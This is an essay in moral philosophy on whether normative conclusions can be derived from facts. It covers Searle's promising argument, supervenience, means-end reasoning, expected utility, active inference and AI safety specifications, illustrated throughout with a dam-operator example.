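Pigden's own criticism develops an idea of R. M. Hare's. For the derivation to work, it must be analytic that people ought to keep their promises, other things being equal. Nobody who understood promising could then deny it. But William Godwin denied it in 1793, and although his view was eccentric, he knew perfectly well what a promise was. He argued that nearly everything a person might promise to do is already right or wrong. If it is right, the person ought to do it anyway, and if it is wrong, the promise is no excuse for doing it.

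Pigden makes the same point with duelling, an institution that has since disappeared. In 1829 the Earl of Winchilsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of plotting to bring in Popery, and refused to apologise. Wellington challenged him. Pigden copies Searle's steps: Wellington issued a valid challenge, so he placed Winchilsea under an obligation to fight or apologise, so Winchilsea was under that obligation, so he ought to have done one or the other. Many people at the time regarded duelling as barbaric and would have rejected the conclusion, though they understood the rules as well as Wellington did. The facts establish only what Winchilsea ought to have done according to the rules of duelling. By the same reasoning, Searle's facts establish only that Jones ought to pay according to the rules of promising.

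Searle separates questions within an institution from questions about whether to have it. He thinks that within the institution of promising, asking whether one ought to keep one's promises is as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides. In his view, the question seems substantial only because people confuse it with whether to accept promising at all. Pigden can accept this distinction, because his complaint is that the "ought" Searle derives holds only within the institution.

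Searle had a further reply to the worry that any institution could then impose duties on anybody. He claimed that obligation is essentially contractual, so nobody can have an obligation without in some sense accepting it, and Winchilsea had accepted nothing. Pigden answers by quoting Hume's remark that subjects in Persia, China, France and Spain believed they were born owing obedience to their princes. Even if they were mistaken, they understood what an obligation is. Searle's claim about consent would not answer Godwin in any case, because people who make promises do consent, and Godwin still denied that their promises bind them.

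The derivation therefore needs the further premise that people morally ought to do whatever the rules of promising require. As Pigden points out, Hume's argument from the approval of spectators was meant to supply this premise, so Searle would need a definition like Hume's. Hage (2022), in *Constructivist Facts as the Bridge Between Is and Ought*, holds that facts about what people ought to do rest on a rough consensus in a social group, but people can still question them. This fits Godwin's position well, and it means that someone who questions the consensus needs a reason other than the consensus to accept or reject the duty.

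Institutions, though, provide some of the most definite bridge principles. Suppose the dam's licence requires the operators to open the gates whenever the forecast puts the river above five metres. Anyone who has the forecast and the licence can then work out what the operators ought to do according to the licence. The farmer can reach the same conclusion and still ask why anyone should respect a licence that lets other people flood the fields.

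### No moral difference without a descriptive difference

If two situations are alike in every descriptive respect, it would be very strange for an action to be right in one and wrong in the other. Philosophers express this by saying that the moral supervenes on the descriptive. Unusually many philosophers accept this claim. *Naturalism and Normativity* notes that even Jonathan Dancy does, though he denies that principles can capture morality.

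Jackson and Pettit (1995), in *Comments On Van Roojen*, use supervenience to argue that every moral claim is equivalent to some descriptive claim. Their premise is that any two possible worlds that are exactly alike descriptively are exactly alike ethically. The description of a world includes everybody's feelings and attitudes, so a follower of Hume could accept the premise. The argument then runs as follows:

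- Take a moral claim E, such as "the operators ought to open the dam", and consider every possible world in which it is true.
- For each of these worlds, write a complete description that contains no moral words.
- Join all the descriptions with "or" to make one enormous descriptive sentence, D.
- If E is true, then one of the descriptions is true, so D is true.
- If D is true, then the actual world is descriptively exactly like some world in which E is true. By the premise, E is true here too.

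So E and D are true in exactly the same possible worlds. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics*, Jackson applies the same construction to single words. For "right", it yields a descriptive predicate that applies to all and only the right actions in every possible world.

This is consistent with Schurz's theorem. If supervenience is true, many of the combinations of facts and norms in his proof are not real possibilities, but logic alone does not exclude them. The step from D to E preserves truth in every possible world without being logically valid, like the step from "this is water" to "this is H₂O".

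Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that Jackson's conclusion about words like "right" requires a stronger and more doubtful kind of supervenience than the one Jackson cites. If a perfectly symmetrical planet had two identical towns and two identical dams, and it were right to open one dam and wrong to open the other, the premise about whole worlds could still hold, because every descriptive duplicate of that world might also contain one right opening and one wrong one. Yet no descriptive predicate could distinguish the two openings. Most people would find such a pair of verdicts arbitrary, so the stronger claim has some appeal too, but it is an additional assumption.

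Philosophers also dispute what the equivalence shows. Jackson and Pettit take it to be a very strong case, though not a proof, that moral properties are descriptive properties. They note that some people would object by pointing to triangles, which are equilateral exactly when they are equiangular, though the two properties may still be different. Stratton-Lake (2018), in *Necessarily co-extensive predicates and reduction*, argues that even if "right" and the long descriptive predicate name a single property, this doesn't tell us what sort of property it is. Chemists first found out what water is made of and then concluded that "water" and "H₂O" apply to the same things, whereas Jackson tries to learn the nature of rightness from the fact that two predicates apply to the same things. Stratton-Lake would first want to find a descriptive respect in which all right actions are alike, and there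 may not be one.

The engineer could ignore this dispute, because D would serve as a bridge principle whether or not it named the property of rightness. But nobody can write D down without already knowing in which worlds the operators ought to open the dam's gates. A simplified case with only two descriptive facts shows how little supervenience helps. The last two columns give the engineer's and the farmer's answers to whether the operators ought to open the gates.

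| The town will flood unless the gates open | Opening them will cover the fields | Engineer | Farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| no | no | no | no |

Each column is a function from the facts to a verdict. There are sixteen possible columns, and supervenience permits all of them, including one on which the operators ought to open the gates only when doing so would cover the fields and save nobody. With ten yes-or-no facts instead of two, the table would have 1,024 rows, and the number of possible columns would have 309 digits. Supervenience requires anyone who judges two cases differently to point to some descriptive difference between them, which both the engineer and the farmer can do.

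Jackson's second step is supposed to pick out the right function. He takes the principles that people generally accept about morality, or would accept after enough reflection and debate, and replaces the moral words in them with blanks. "Right" then stands for whichever descriptive property fills its blank when other properties fill the other blanks. Williamson objects that this assumes only one set of properties fits. The weaker the shared principles are, the more likely it is that some set fits them, but also that several do. For instance, nearly everyone accepts that people should prevent disasters and respect what belongs to others, and both columns in the table are compatible with those principles.

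### Whether observation could confirm a norm

Chemists discovered the nature of water by experiment, and moral inquiry might work in a similar way. Schurz (1997), in *Are Synthetic Bridge Principles Scientifically Justifiable?*, rules out the simplest version of this idea. Ethical concepts are not empirical concepts, so no bridge principle is an empirical law, not even a statistical one. An inspector can see that the gates are shut but cannot see in the same way that they ought to be open. However, physicists have good evidence about forces, which nobody can see either.

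Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, predicts no movements by itself. Combined with the law of gravitation and the masses and positions of the planets, it predicts their orbits, so astronomers test all of these together. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they kept the laws and assumed another planet existed, which turned out to be Neptune. Schurz asks whether an ethical theory that includes synthetic bridge principles could gain support as a whole, as Newton's theory did, and concludes that it could not.

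The main reason for doubt is that norms guide conduct rather than predict it. If a planet leaves its predicted orbit, either the theory or one of the assumptions about the planets is false. If the operators leave the gates shut when, according to an ethical theory, they ought to open them, the theory may still be true, because the operators may simply have done wrong. Deleting every "ought" from the theory would leave its predictions about the river, the gates and the operators unchanged. An ethical theory might correctly predict which decisions the townspeople will condemn, but this would only confirm a descriptive theory about the townspeople.

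Observation can still bear on norms, however. Suppose that the operators ought to have opened the gates if the river was rising, and that they had no duty to open them. Then the river was not rising. Diggin, in *Ethical Evidence*, argues that people can legitimately use ethical propositions as evidence for empirical conclusions, including in social science. If the gauge shows that the river was rising, one of the two ethical premises must be false. This resembles the holistic testing that Schurz describes. But the gauge reading does not settle which premise to give up, and the engineer and the farmer would give up different ones.

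The naturalist moral realists Richard Boyd and Nicholas Sturgeon give the bolder answer that moral facts do explain what happens. In one of Sturgeon's examples, historians ask why a strong movement against slavery arose in Britain, France and North America in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when slavery was thousands of years old. A common explanation is that the slavery practised in those countries' colonies and in the United States was much worse than earlier forms. "Worse" is a moral word here, and it seems to be part of the explanation. Moral claims can also help predict what people will do. If the operators ought to open the gates, and are conscientious, well informed and able to open them, they probably will.

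A sceptic can reply that the violence, the overwork and the separation of families explain the opposition to slavery, and that calling them "worse" adds nothing. Naturalists answer that the badness of slavery consists in facts like these, so the two explanations do not compete. Heat can melt ice even though heat is only the motion of molecules. This is a fair defence of the claim that moral facts exist and have effects, but it does not establish which facts are the moral ones. Abolition also provoked opposition, and a historian who treats opposition to slavery as a response to injustice and opposition to abolition as a defence of it already has a view about what is unjust.

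The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related problem that Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raise. Suppose that "good" named whichever property plays a certain part in explaining events, as "water" names whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers. In another possible world, a different property might play that part. If people there called something good and people here denied it, the two groups would be talking about different properties and would not contradict each other. Yet they do seem to disagree. If they do, finding the explanatory property would not settle what either group ought to pursue.

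Boyd identifies goodness with a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs and tend to sustain one another, such as security, friendship and cooperation. The engineer can investigate these things, but opening the gates protects the town's security at the expense of the farmer's, so the operators would also need to know how to weigh one against the other. A good explanation of past events does not necessarily provide those weights.

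Operators who have to decide tonight could use the licence or a definition such as "the right action is the one with the most expected pleasure", because either one, combined with a good enough forecast, selects an action. Supervenience never does. Hume's spectators select an action only when they agree, and Boyd's cluster does so only when the needs do not conflict. But someone first has to adopt the licence or the definition, and the farmer can refuse without making a mistake about the river or the word "ought".

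## From a predictive model to a recommended action

Someone who already has an aim seems to need only facts to work out what to do. The philosopher Max Black based an argument against Hume's law on this idea in *The Gap Between "Is" and "Should"* (1964). He imagined a chess game between Bobby Fischer and Mikhail Botvinnik:

- Fischer wants to mate Botvinnik.
- The one and only way to mate Botvinnik is to move the queen.
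- Therefore Fischer should move the queen.

The premises describe what Fischer wants and which move would win, but the conclusion contains a "should". The engineer at the dam could argue the same way. The operators want the town to stay dry, and it will stay dry only if they open the gates, so they should open them. This argument needs no licence and no definition of "good", because the operators' wishes seem to supply what the forecast lacks.

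### Black's defence of the argument

As Jedynak explains in *Artykuły o treści etycznej w «The Philosophical Review»* (1967), a Polish review of the debate, Black held that his conclusion also advises Fischer and urges him to act. He did not think it was a disguised statement of fact. He thought anyone who accepted the premises but rejected the conclusion was probably joking or using the words in another sense. He blamed the popularity of Hume's law partly on the mistaken belief that a valid argument cannot introduce a new term in its conclusion. For example, "A citizen is a person, so a married citizen is a married person" is valid even though "married" occurs only in the conclusion.

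But "married" is vacuous there in Pigden's sense, since the argument would be just as valid with "Polish" or "left-handed" in its place. The "should" in the chess argument is not vacuous, because the premises do not entail that Fischer hopes to move the queen or that he will. If the argument is valid, that is because of a link between wanting and "should", such as the principle that people should do whatever is the only way to get what they want. Black in effect treats this bridge principle as part of the meaning of "should".

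*On Hume's Is-Ought Thesis* objects that Black argued against the wrong thesis. He took Hume to hold that only statements of fact follow from statements of fact, whereas the usual thesis is that no ethical statement follows from them. Advice about chess is hardly an ethical statement, so Black could be right about Fischer without refuting the usual thesis. This reply doesn't defeat the engineer's version, though, because "the operators should open the gates" can easily be an ethical statement.

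M. F. Cohen replied to Black in 1965 that a sentence whose function is to advise is neither true nor false, and so cannot be the conclusion of a valid argument. If that were correct, "the operators ought to open the gates" would not follow even from "the operators ought to do everything on this list" and "opening the gates is on this list", and few people would reject that inference to defend Hume's law.

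Black left a different gap, between reasoning and practice. He conceded that an adviser could state both premises to Fischer and, without being irrational, decline to draw the conclusion, because giving advice is something a person decides to do. He thought the agent has to cross this gap by acting. Humberstone's survey in Gabbay, Horty and colleagues' *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2021) mentions a similar idea from 1973 by the ethicist Peter Singer (not the Singer who proposed norm-invariance). Peter Singer thought the serious gap is between recognising how things are and taking that as a reason to act, and that it matters less which of these is called a moral belief.

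This creates a dilemma for Black in the Fischer example. If "Fischer should move the queen" means only that moving it will get him what he wants, it follows from the premises, and Botvinnik can agree with it while hoping that Fischer does something else. If it means that Fischer has good enough reason to move the queen, we also need to know whether he has good enough reason to want the mate. He might not, for example, if he is playing a sick child and has promised to lose.

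### Two places for the "ought"

On one view, Black's conclusion is only the hypothetical claim that if Fischer wants to mate, he should move the queen. *'Is', 'Ought' and the Voluntaristic Fallacy* (1997) rejects this view, which it associates with J. L. Mackie. It argues that people say "if Smith wants it" when they are merely supposing that he does. Someone who knows that Smith wants a thing can drop the "if" and conclude that Smith ought to take the best way of getting it, other things being equal. The paper is right about the use of "if", but dropping it is safe only if the conditional is true.

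Suppose a saboteur wants the town to flood, and the only way to flood it is to keep the gates shut. By the same reasoning, the saboteur ought to keep the gates shut. One could object that other things are not equal here, because flooding a town is wrong. But then the saboteur's wish is not enough to support the conclusion, and one also has to evaluate the end.

Immanuel Kant called an instruction that applies to people only because they have a certain end a hypothetical imperative. He based such imperatives on the principle that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means to it that are in his power, so far as reason governs what he does. Kant regarded this as analytic, because willing an end, unlike merely wishing for it, includes being set on bringing it about. Suppose the operators claim to be set on keeping the town dry and know that only opening the gates will do it. If they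 have no intention of opening the gates, they are either irrational or not really set on keeping the town dry. The principle connects willing an end with willing the means to it, whatever the end is, so the saboteur conforms to it too.

Georg Henrik von Wright's practical inference has a similar limit. In his best-known example, a man wants to make a hut habitable, and it won't become habitable unless he heats it, so he must heat it. The "must" means that heating the hut is necessary for the man's aim. In a later version, von Wright replaced this conclusion with one about what the man does. The man intends to bring something about, thinks he can't do so without a certain action, and so sets himself to perform it. That version can explain why the operators opened the gates or why the saboteur kept them shut, but it doesn't recommend either action.

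John Broome has clarified these cases by asking how much of the sentence the "ought" governs. Let E be "you have the end" and M "you take the means". In the notation of deontic logic, the two readings are:

| Reading | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | E → OM | If you have the end, you ought to take the means. |
| Wide scope | O(E → M) | You ought to (take the means if you have the end). |

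On the narrow reading, the saboteur ought to keep the gates shut because he has the end. The wide reading does not imply this, because he can comply with it either by keeping the gates shut or by giving up his plan. Suppose that in every acceptable world he has no wish to flood anything and the gates are open. E is false in all those worlds, so E → M is true in them, and O(E → M) is therefore true. In the actual world he does have the wish, so E is true. But OM is false, since the gates are open in the acceptable worlds.

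For the same reason, the wide reading gives Fischer no plain "ought". He could satisfy it by losing interest in the mate. Deriving OM also requires OE, the premise that he ought to have the end, which is as normative as the premise "the town ought to stay dry" in the means-end derivation in deontic logic.

Standard deontic logic doesn't fully capture Broome's idea. If no acceptable world contains the saboteur's wish, then O(E → X) is true for any X, so he also ought to (open the gates if he wants a flood). The formula therefore doesn't express the special connection between an end and the means to it, which needs a stricter notion of rational requirement than O provides.

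We could also treat conditional obligation as basic. Xavier Parent surveys logics that do this in Gabbay and colleagues' handbook. These logics rank worlds from better to worse, and "B is obligatory given A" is true when B holds in all the best worlds where A holds. Among the worlds where the saboteur wants a flood, the best are presumably those where he fails to cause one. So given his wish, it is obligatory that the gates open. Conditional obligation in this sense depends on the ranking of worlds, not on the agent's aims, so having an aim cannot create a duty to pursue it.

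These logics are also more useful to the engineer because they allow exceptions. Opening the gates can be obligatory given that the river is rising, but not given that the river is rising and a maintenance crew is standing below the gates. In these logics, "B is obligatory" does not follow from "B is obligatory given A" and "A is true", because some further fact may change what is best. An engineer who wants a definite recommendation therefore has to decide when they know enough of the facts.

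### The dam with numbers

Fischer knew exactly what his move would achieve, but the operators usually have only probabilities, and they can't work out how much risk to accept just from wanting the town to stay dry. In an essay on rationality, Black proposed that an action under risk is rational to the extent that the agent's good reasons support it. This is hard to deny, but it leaves open how to weigh a small chance of a disaster against a loss that is certain.

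Expected utility theory provides a rule for doing so. It requires a probability for each outcome given each action, which a world model can supply, and a number for how good or bad each outcome is, called its utility. The expected utility of an action a is the sum, over all outcomes o, of

P(o given a) × U(o).

The rule is to choose the action for which this sum is largest.

Suppose opening the gates will certainly flood the farmland and save the town. Leaving them shut will keep the farmland dry but flood the town with probability 0.1. The utility is 0 if nothing floods and −1 if the farmland floods. If flooding the town is 20 times as bad as flooding the farmland, its utility is −20, and leaving the gates shut has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 0 = −2. Opening them has an expected utility of −1, so the operators should open them. If flooding the town is only 5 times as bad,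 leaving the gates shut has an expected utility of −0.5 and is the better choice.

A more cautious operator might reject the rule and compare only the worst outcome of each action. With the second set of losses, the worst outcome is −1 for opening and −5 for holding, so this operator again opens the gates.

| Loss if farmland floods | Loss if town floods | Rule | Value of opening | Value of holding | Recommendation |
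|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Expected utility | −1 | −2 | Open |
| 1 | 5 | Expected utility | −1 | −0.5 | Hold |
| 1 | 5 | Worst case | −1 | −5 | Open |

The world model is the same in every row, but the choice of rule affects both the recommendation and which parts of the forecast matter. Under expected utility, the recommendation changes when the town's loss is 10 times the farmland's. A better forecast that left the probability at 0.1 would not resolve the disagreement between someone who puts the ratio at 20 and someone who puts it at 5. Under the worst-case rule, the probability makes no difference unless it is zero, so the operators would open the gates even if holding them had a one-in-a-million chance of flooding the town.

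Here the utilities and the decision rule together connect the forecast to the recommendation. If the utilities measure how strongly the operators want each outcome, they are facts about the operators, and the normative step is the claim that operators ought to maximise the expected satisfaction of their own wants. If the utilities instead measure how bad the outcomes really are, assigning the numbers is already a value judgement.

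The farmer could object to both. Someone who believes that nobody ought to flood another person's land without consent might not weigh the flooded fields as a loss of 1 against a larger loss elsewhere. For this farmer, opening the gates is not an available option. One can still apply expected utility to the remaining options, but only after a different norm has ruled out opening the gates.

### What coherent preferences leave open

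Economists often justify expected utility with a representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. In the best-known version, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern consider preferences among gambles with known probabilities. The conditions are as follows:

- For any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
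- An agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- An agent who prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the gamble is the same.

The proof gives a method for finding the utilities. An operator compares the certain flooding of the farmland with a gamble that floods the town with probability p and otherwise floods nothing. If the operator is indifferent when p is 0.05, the loss from flooding the town must be 20 times the loss from flooding the farmland, because 0.05 × 20 = 1. If the operator is indifferent when p is 0.2, the town's loss is 5 times the farmland's. Only the zero and the unit of the utility scale remain arbitrary.

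The numbers thus summarise the operator's existing preferences. Telling an operator to open the gates because the town's utility is −20 does little more than point out what follows from those preferences. Operators with ratios of 20 and 5 can both satisfy all four conditions, as can a saboteur who likes floods and prefers larger ones, so the theorem gives no grounds for choosing among their preferences.

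The theorem also doesn't imply that people ought to satisfy its conditions. The worst-case operator violates the third one. This operator prefers a dry valley to flooded farmland and flooded farmland to a flooded town, but would choose flooded farmland over any gamble with even the slightest chance of flooding the town. So no such gamble is exactly as good to the operator as flooded farmland. The theorem shows that no ordinary utility function represents these preferences, but the operator can accept that result without thinking the preferences are mistaken.

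Defenders of the conditions also argue that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little to exchange C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and end up with the original item and less money. This gives anyone who ought to avoid pointless losses a good reason to avoid circular preferences, but that "ought" is an additional premise. Even with that premise, the requirement has wide scope in Broome's sense. A person can break the circle by changing any of the three preferences, and coherence does not determine which one.

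### Preferences written as predictions

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience that researchers also use to build artificial agents, seems to need no separate utility function. It treats both perception and action as ways of reducing surprise. An agent has a generative model, which assigns probabilities to what it may observe, and it updates the model to fit its observations. *Scaling active inference* (2019) puts the agent's goals in this model too, as prior preferences for favourable observations. An agent in charge of the dam would in a sense expect the town to be dry and act to keep it dry. If this account were complete, a model of the world would be enough to determine what the agent should do.

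*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) points out that researchers write P both for the probability of an observation according to the model and for the agent's preference for that observation, which makes the preferences seem to be part of the model. But the two distributions usually differ. The preferences also tend to stay constant during a run, whereas predictions about the river have to change when it rains.

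In planning, the agent compares the two. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, describe the part of the theory that represents what the agent wants to achieve as a divergence between a predicted distribution and a preferred one. If Q is the prediction and C the preferred distribution, the divergence for an action a is the sum, over all observations o, of

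Q(o given a) × ln(Q(o given a) / C(o)).

The agent favours actions that make this small. Expected free energy, the quantity it minimises, also depends on how uncertain the agent will still be about the state of the world after making its observations. One can ignore that uncertainty at the dam if the operators can clearly see what has flooded.

To compare this with expected utility, suppose that a designer converts losses into preferred probabilities, so that each extra unit of loss makes an outcome less probable by a factor of about 2.7 (the number e). If L is the loss from flooding the town, the divergence is 1 for opening and 0.1 × L − 0.325 for holding, plus a constant that is the same for both. The 0.325 measures how uncertain the outcome of holding is. When L is 20, holding scores 1.675, so the agent opens the gates. When L is 5, holding scores 0.175, so the agent holds. These are the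 same recommendations as before. But when L is 12, holding scores 0.875, so this agent holds, while an agent that maximises expected utility opens, because the expected utility is −1 for opening and −1.2 for holding.

The difference arises because C spreads probability over several outcomes, so an action with an uncertain result can match C better than an action with a certain one. Active inference and expected utility both combine a set of preferences with predictions, but their rules for doing so can lead to different recommended actions.

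*Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) describes a framework in which a designer can specify preferences for some variables and not for others. It treats a missing preference as "liking whatever we predict will happen". C is then the same as Q for every action, so the divergence for that variable is always zero and gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. An agent with preferences about the town and none about the farmland would be indifferent to whether the fields flooded. This resembles the axiom that whatever is the case ought to be the case, which also doesn't help the operators decide what to do.

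*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) lists several sources for an agent's preferences. Designers can specify favourable observations, for example with a snapshot of the environment in the state they want, or reuse the rewards from an existing reinforcement learning task. An agent can also learn preferences from its own past experience or from expert demonstrations. Torresan and colleagues complain that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify preferences. They compare hard and soft goals, each with and without intermediate goals. These choices affect how an agent learns and pursues a goal, but someone must already have selected the goal.

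### Specifications and safeguards

Engineers who design a system for the dam could state the norm separately from the prediction, as a proposal called guaranteed safe AI requires. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines the approach by three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states a property that people want the system to have. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system has this property, provided the world model is right.

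Suppose the dam's specification requires the probability of flooding the town to stay below 0.05. According to the world model, that probability is 0.1 if the gates stay shut and zero if they open. The verifier can therefore certify a control program that opens the gates, but not one that keeps them shut. The farmer would instead specify that the program never release water onto the fields without consent, which reverses both results. If the town adopts both specifications, no program can satisfy them. The verifier can establish that they conflict, but it provides no basis for choosing which one to relax.

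The guarantee is a descriptive statement that a program meets a condition, and the farmer can check the proof and accept it. The normative step is choosing the specification, when people decide that programs must meet this condition and no other.

The specification also affects the description of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. How much detail the model needs depends on the specification and on how people will use the system, so it need not be complete. If the specification concerns only the town, a model that omits the farmland can be adequate, and a correct proof will not show that the fields are going to flood. A norm can therefore influence the choice of what to predict before anyone evaluates an outcome.

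Later work makes the world model more flexible but keeps this division. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn predictive models that can be formally analyzed, so that verification can continue as the agent learns. The agent could then detect and correct deviations from intended specifications. Better learning would help it notice that the river no longer behaves as predicted, but the intentions still come from people.

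Yu (2026) argues in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to show that a world model is safe. Yu divides the use of such a model into six stages and separates "dynamics and imagination", where the system predicts, from "evaluation and planning". An error at either stage can lead to an unsafe decision. In the dam example, a system with a perfect forecast can still flood the town if it assigns the wrong losses to the outcomes.

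*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes reducing the danger with a "Scientist AI" that makes predictions but does not pursue goals of its own. It could help human scientists, help researchers build more advanced AI safely, and serve as a guardrail that checks the actions an AI agent proposes. In the first use, it could report the flood probabilities and leave the decision to the operators. But a guardrail has to allow or block each action, and a probability alone does not determine which.

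A guardrail of this kind needs a definition of harm and a threshold for its probability. If only damage to the town counts as harm, opening has a probability of harm of 0 and holding has one of 0.1. A threshold of 0.05 then blocks holding, while a threshold of 0.2 permits it. If flooding the farmland also counts as harm, opening has a probability of harm of 1, and the lower threshold blocks both actions.

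The gates are already shut. If the guardrail would block both opening them and keeping them shut, vetoing the agent's proposal to open them leaves them shut unless someone intervenes. The town then faces a risk the guardrail would have refused to approve. A rule that compares each action with a threshold needs to specify what happens after a refusal and whether doing nothing counts as an action.

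The threshold also reflects a judgement about how bad the outcomes are. An operator who maximises expected utility and thinks flooding the town is 20 times as bad as flooding the farmland should open the gates whenever the probability of losing the town is above 0.05. If the operator thinks it is only 5 times as bad, the threshold is 0.2. In this simple case, choosing between the two thresholds also means choosing how much worse it is to flood the town than the farmland. This does not defeat the proposal, whose main purpose is to avoid building a powerful system that people cannot control, but a predictor without goals can act as a safeguard only if people give it a standard.

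### From choices back to the model

These designs combine predictions with a norm to obtain an action. One can also start from an agent's policy, which is whatever determines the action it takes in each situation. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that one can extract a model of the environment from the policy of a sufficiently capable agent. The more complex the goals the agent can achieve, and the better it achieves them, the more accurate the model must be. This holds even for agents that engineers train without building a world model, hoping to avoid the difficulty of learning one. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose their actions partly at random.

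The dam example shows how choices can reveal predictions. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility for whatever losses a tester gives it. The tester sets the loss from flooding the farmland at 1 and raises the loss from flooding the town step by step. If the agent keeps the gates closed until the town's loss reaches 10 and opens them from then on, it must be treating the probability of a flood as 0.1. A single choice reveals less. If the agent opens the gates when the town's loss is 20, that shows only that it puts the probability at 0.05 or more. The test works because the agent can pursue many different goals and the tester knows which one it is pursuing.

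Richens and colleagues' account gives no support to the reverse claim, that a good enough world model would contain a goal or a policy. They describe three methods, each of which uses two of these things to find the third. Planning uses a world model and a goal to determine a policy, their own method uses a policy and a goal to identify a world model, and inverse planning uses a policy and a world model to identify a goal. Someone who knows only that holding the gates floods the town with probability 0.1 cannot work out whether the town's loss is 5 or 20, or whether the person at the controls is a saboteur.

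A richer model would describe people as well as rivers. It might record that the engineer puts the ratio of losses at 20, the farmer puts it at 5, and most of the townspeople agree with the engineer. It could then predict who will protest after each decision. But it would contain several sets of preferences, and an agent using the model would still have to act on one of them or combine them.

Some recent systems make the division harder to see. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" loosely, for anything from a learned simulator to a model that generates future observations and actions together. Zhu shows that conditional prediction can unify world modelling and policy learning, so a system doesn't need a separate model for each. If engineers train such a system on the dam's records, it might predict that the river will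 rise and that the operators will open the gates. Both predictions are descriptive. If the engineers then connect its output to the motors, so that the gates move whenever it predicts that the operators would move them, it will control the dam without any utilities, specification or threshold. By connecting it this way, the engineers have adopted the rule of doing what the operators in the records would have done. The predictions don't determine that rule, since a saboteur could wire the same output to move the gates the opposite way.

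## Whether a bridge principle must be stated to be used

Engineers who connect the gate motors to a prediction of what the operators would do have adopted a rule, even if they never write it down. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) showed that everyone who reasons has to follow some rules without stating them. A tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A) and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing (B). But it won't accept that the two sides are equal to each other (Z) without a further premise (C), "If A and B are true, Z must be true." When Achilles adds C, the tortoise accepts it but asks for another premise, "If A and B and C are true, Z must be true." Each premise Achilles adds leads to a demand for another, so he never gets the tortoise to accept Z.

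The farmer could treat the engineer in the same way. Suppose the farmer accepts both the forecast and the principle that people ought to take any step needed to keep a town from flooding, but asks for a premise connecting these to the conclusion. The farmer can repeat the request after each premise the engineer adds, so at some point the engineer has to draw the conclusion without adding another. So even an argument with an explicit bridge principle relies on a rule that nobody has stated as a premise. The step from the forecast to the advice might also rely on such a rule, without needing the principle about floods.

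*Is, Ought, and the Regress Argument* (2018) uses Carroll's dialogue to defend this idea against William Frankena. Frankena held that someone who calls an act wrong because it injures somebody tacitly assumes that injurious acts are wrong. The article replies that hardly anyone believes this, since many people think some punishments are both injurious and right. If a woman drops a bowling ball out of a window, one can justifiably conclude that she did something wrong without believing that everyone who does this does wrong. According to the article, adding "other things being equal" to the principle probably contributes nothing except the worry that other things might not be equal.

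Frankena also thought that a rule of inference would hardly differ in substance from the matching premise and would need the same justification. The article answers that an inference is something people do, so its usefulness can justify it, whereas a belief has to be supported by reasons to think it true. For example, a diner who isn't sure whether harming animals is wrong might reasonably conclude, to be on the safe side, that they shouldn't order the steak. But one can easily state the diner's caution as a principle, such as "nobody should risk doing wrong for the sake of a meal", which others can dispute. The article is right that the diner need not have believed this beforehand, but Frankena still seems right that defending the inference is much the same as defending the principle.

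Carroll's dialogue also doesn't show which steps people may leave unstated. Someone who always requires another premise before drawing a conclusion can't reason about anything, but the farmer can refuse to infer duties from floods and still reason well about rivers, land and duties. The engineer can therefore expect the farmer to follow the rules of logic without being given a defence of them, but has to defend the rule about floods.

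### Premises and rules of inference

Magnus and Mandle (2014), in *What kind of is-ought gap is there*, compare the step from "is" to "ought" with induction. Chemists who melt one sample of bismuth infer that all bismuth melts at the same temperature. They don't do this with wax, which is a mixture that varies between samples. The philosopher John Norton would add an explicit premise that all samples of bismuth are the same element. Ingo Brigandt thinks instead that chemists rely on a rule of inference that is part of understanding what bismuth is, and that scientists often use such rules before they can state them.

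Magnus and Mandle argue that both sides run the same risk. If samples of bismuth did vary, Norton's chemists would have a false premise and Brigandt's would have an unreliable rule, but they would make the same mistakes. As Magnus had written earlier, "the weight is the same in either case". Similarly, logicians can get from "P and Q" to Q with a rule that permits the step or with the axiom "if P and Q, then Q", and they can prove the same conclusions either way.

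One can treat "the weather is gorgeous, so we ought to go on a picnic" as an argument with a missing premise about weather and picnics, or as an inference that is acceptable as it stands. There is an is-ought gap if one insists on the premise, and otherwise there isn't. Magnus and Mandle conclude that logic doesn't determine whether the gap exists. People decide whether to require normative premises, and can decide differently in different contexts.

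In their main example, a man called Nate is about to step into an open pit. A friend who immediately infers that they ought to warn him will do better than one who stops to work out a premise with all the right exceptions. But suppose a bystander comes from a country where falling into pits brings good luck, and asks why the friend shouted. The friend can then state the principle that people should warn anyone who is about to fall into a pit, and the two can discuss whether it is true. Magnus and Mandle draw on Robert Brandom, who thinks "if … then" sentences let people state, and so examine, inferences they already accept. Similarly, operators who all agree about floods can go straight from the forecast to opening the gates, while the engineer and the farmer need to discuss the principle.

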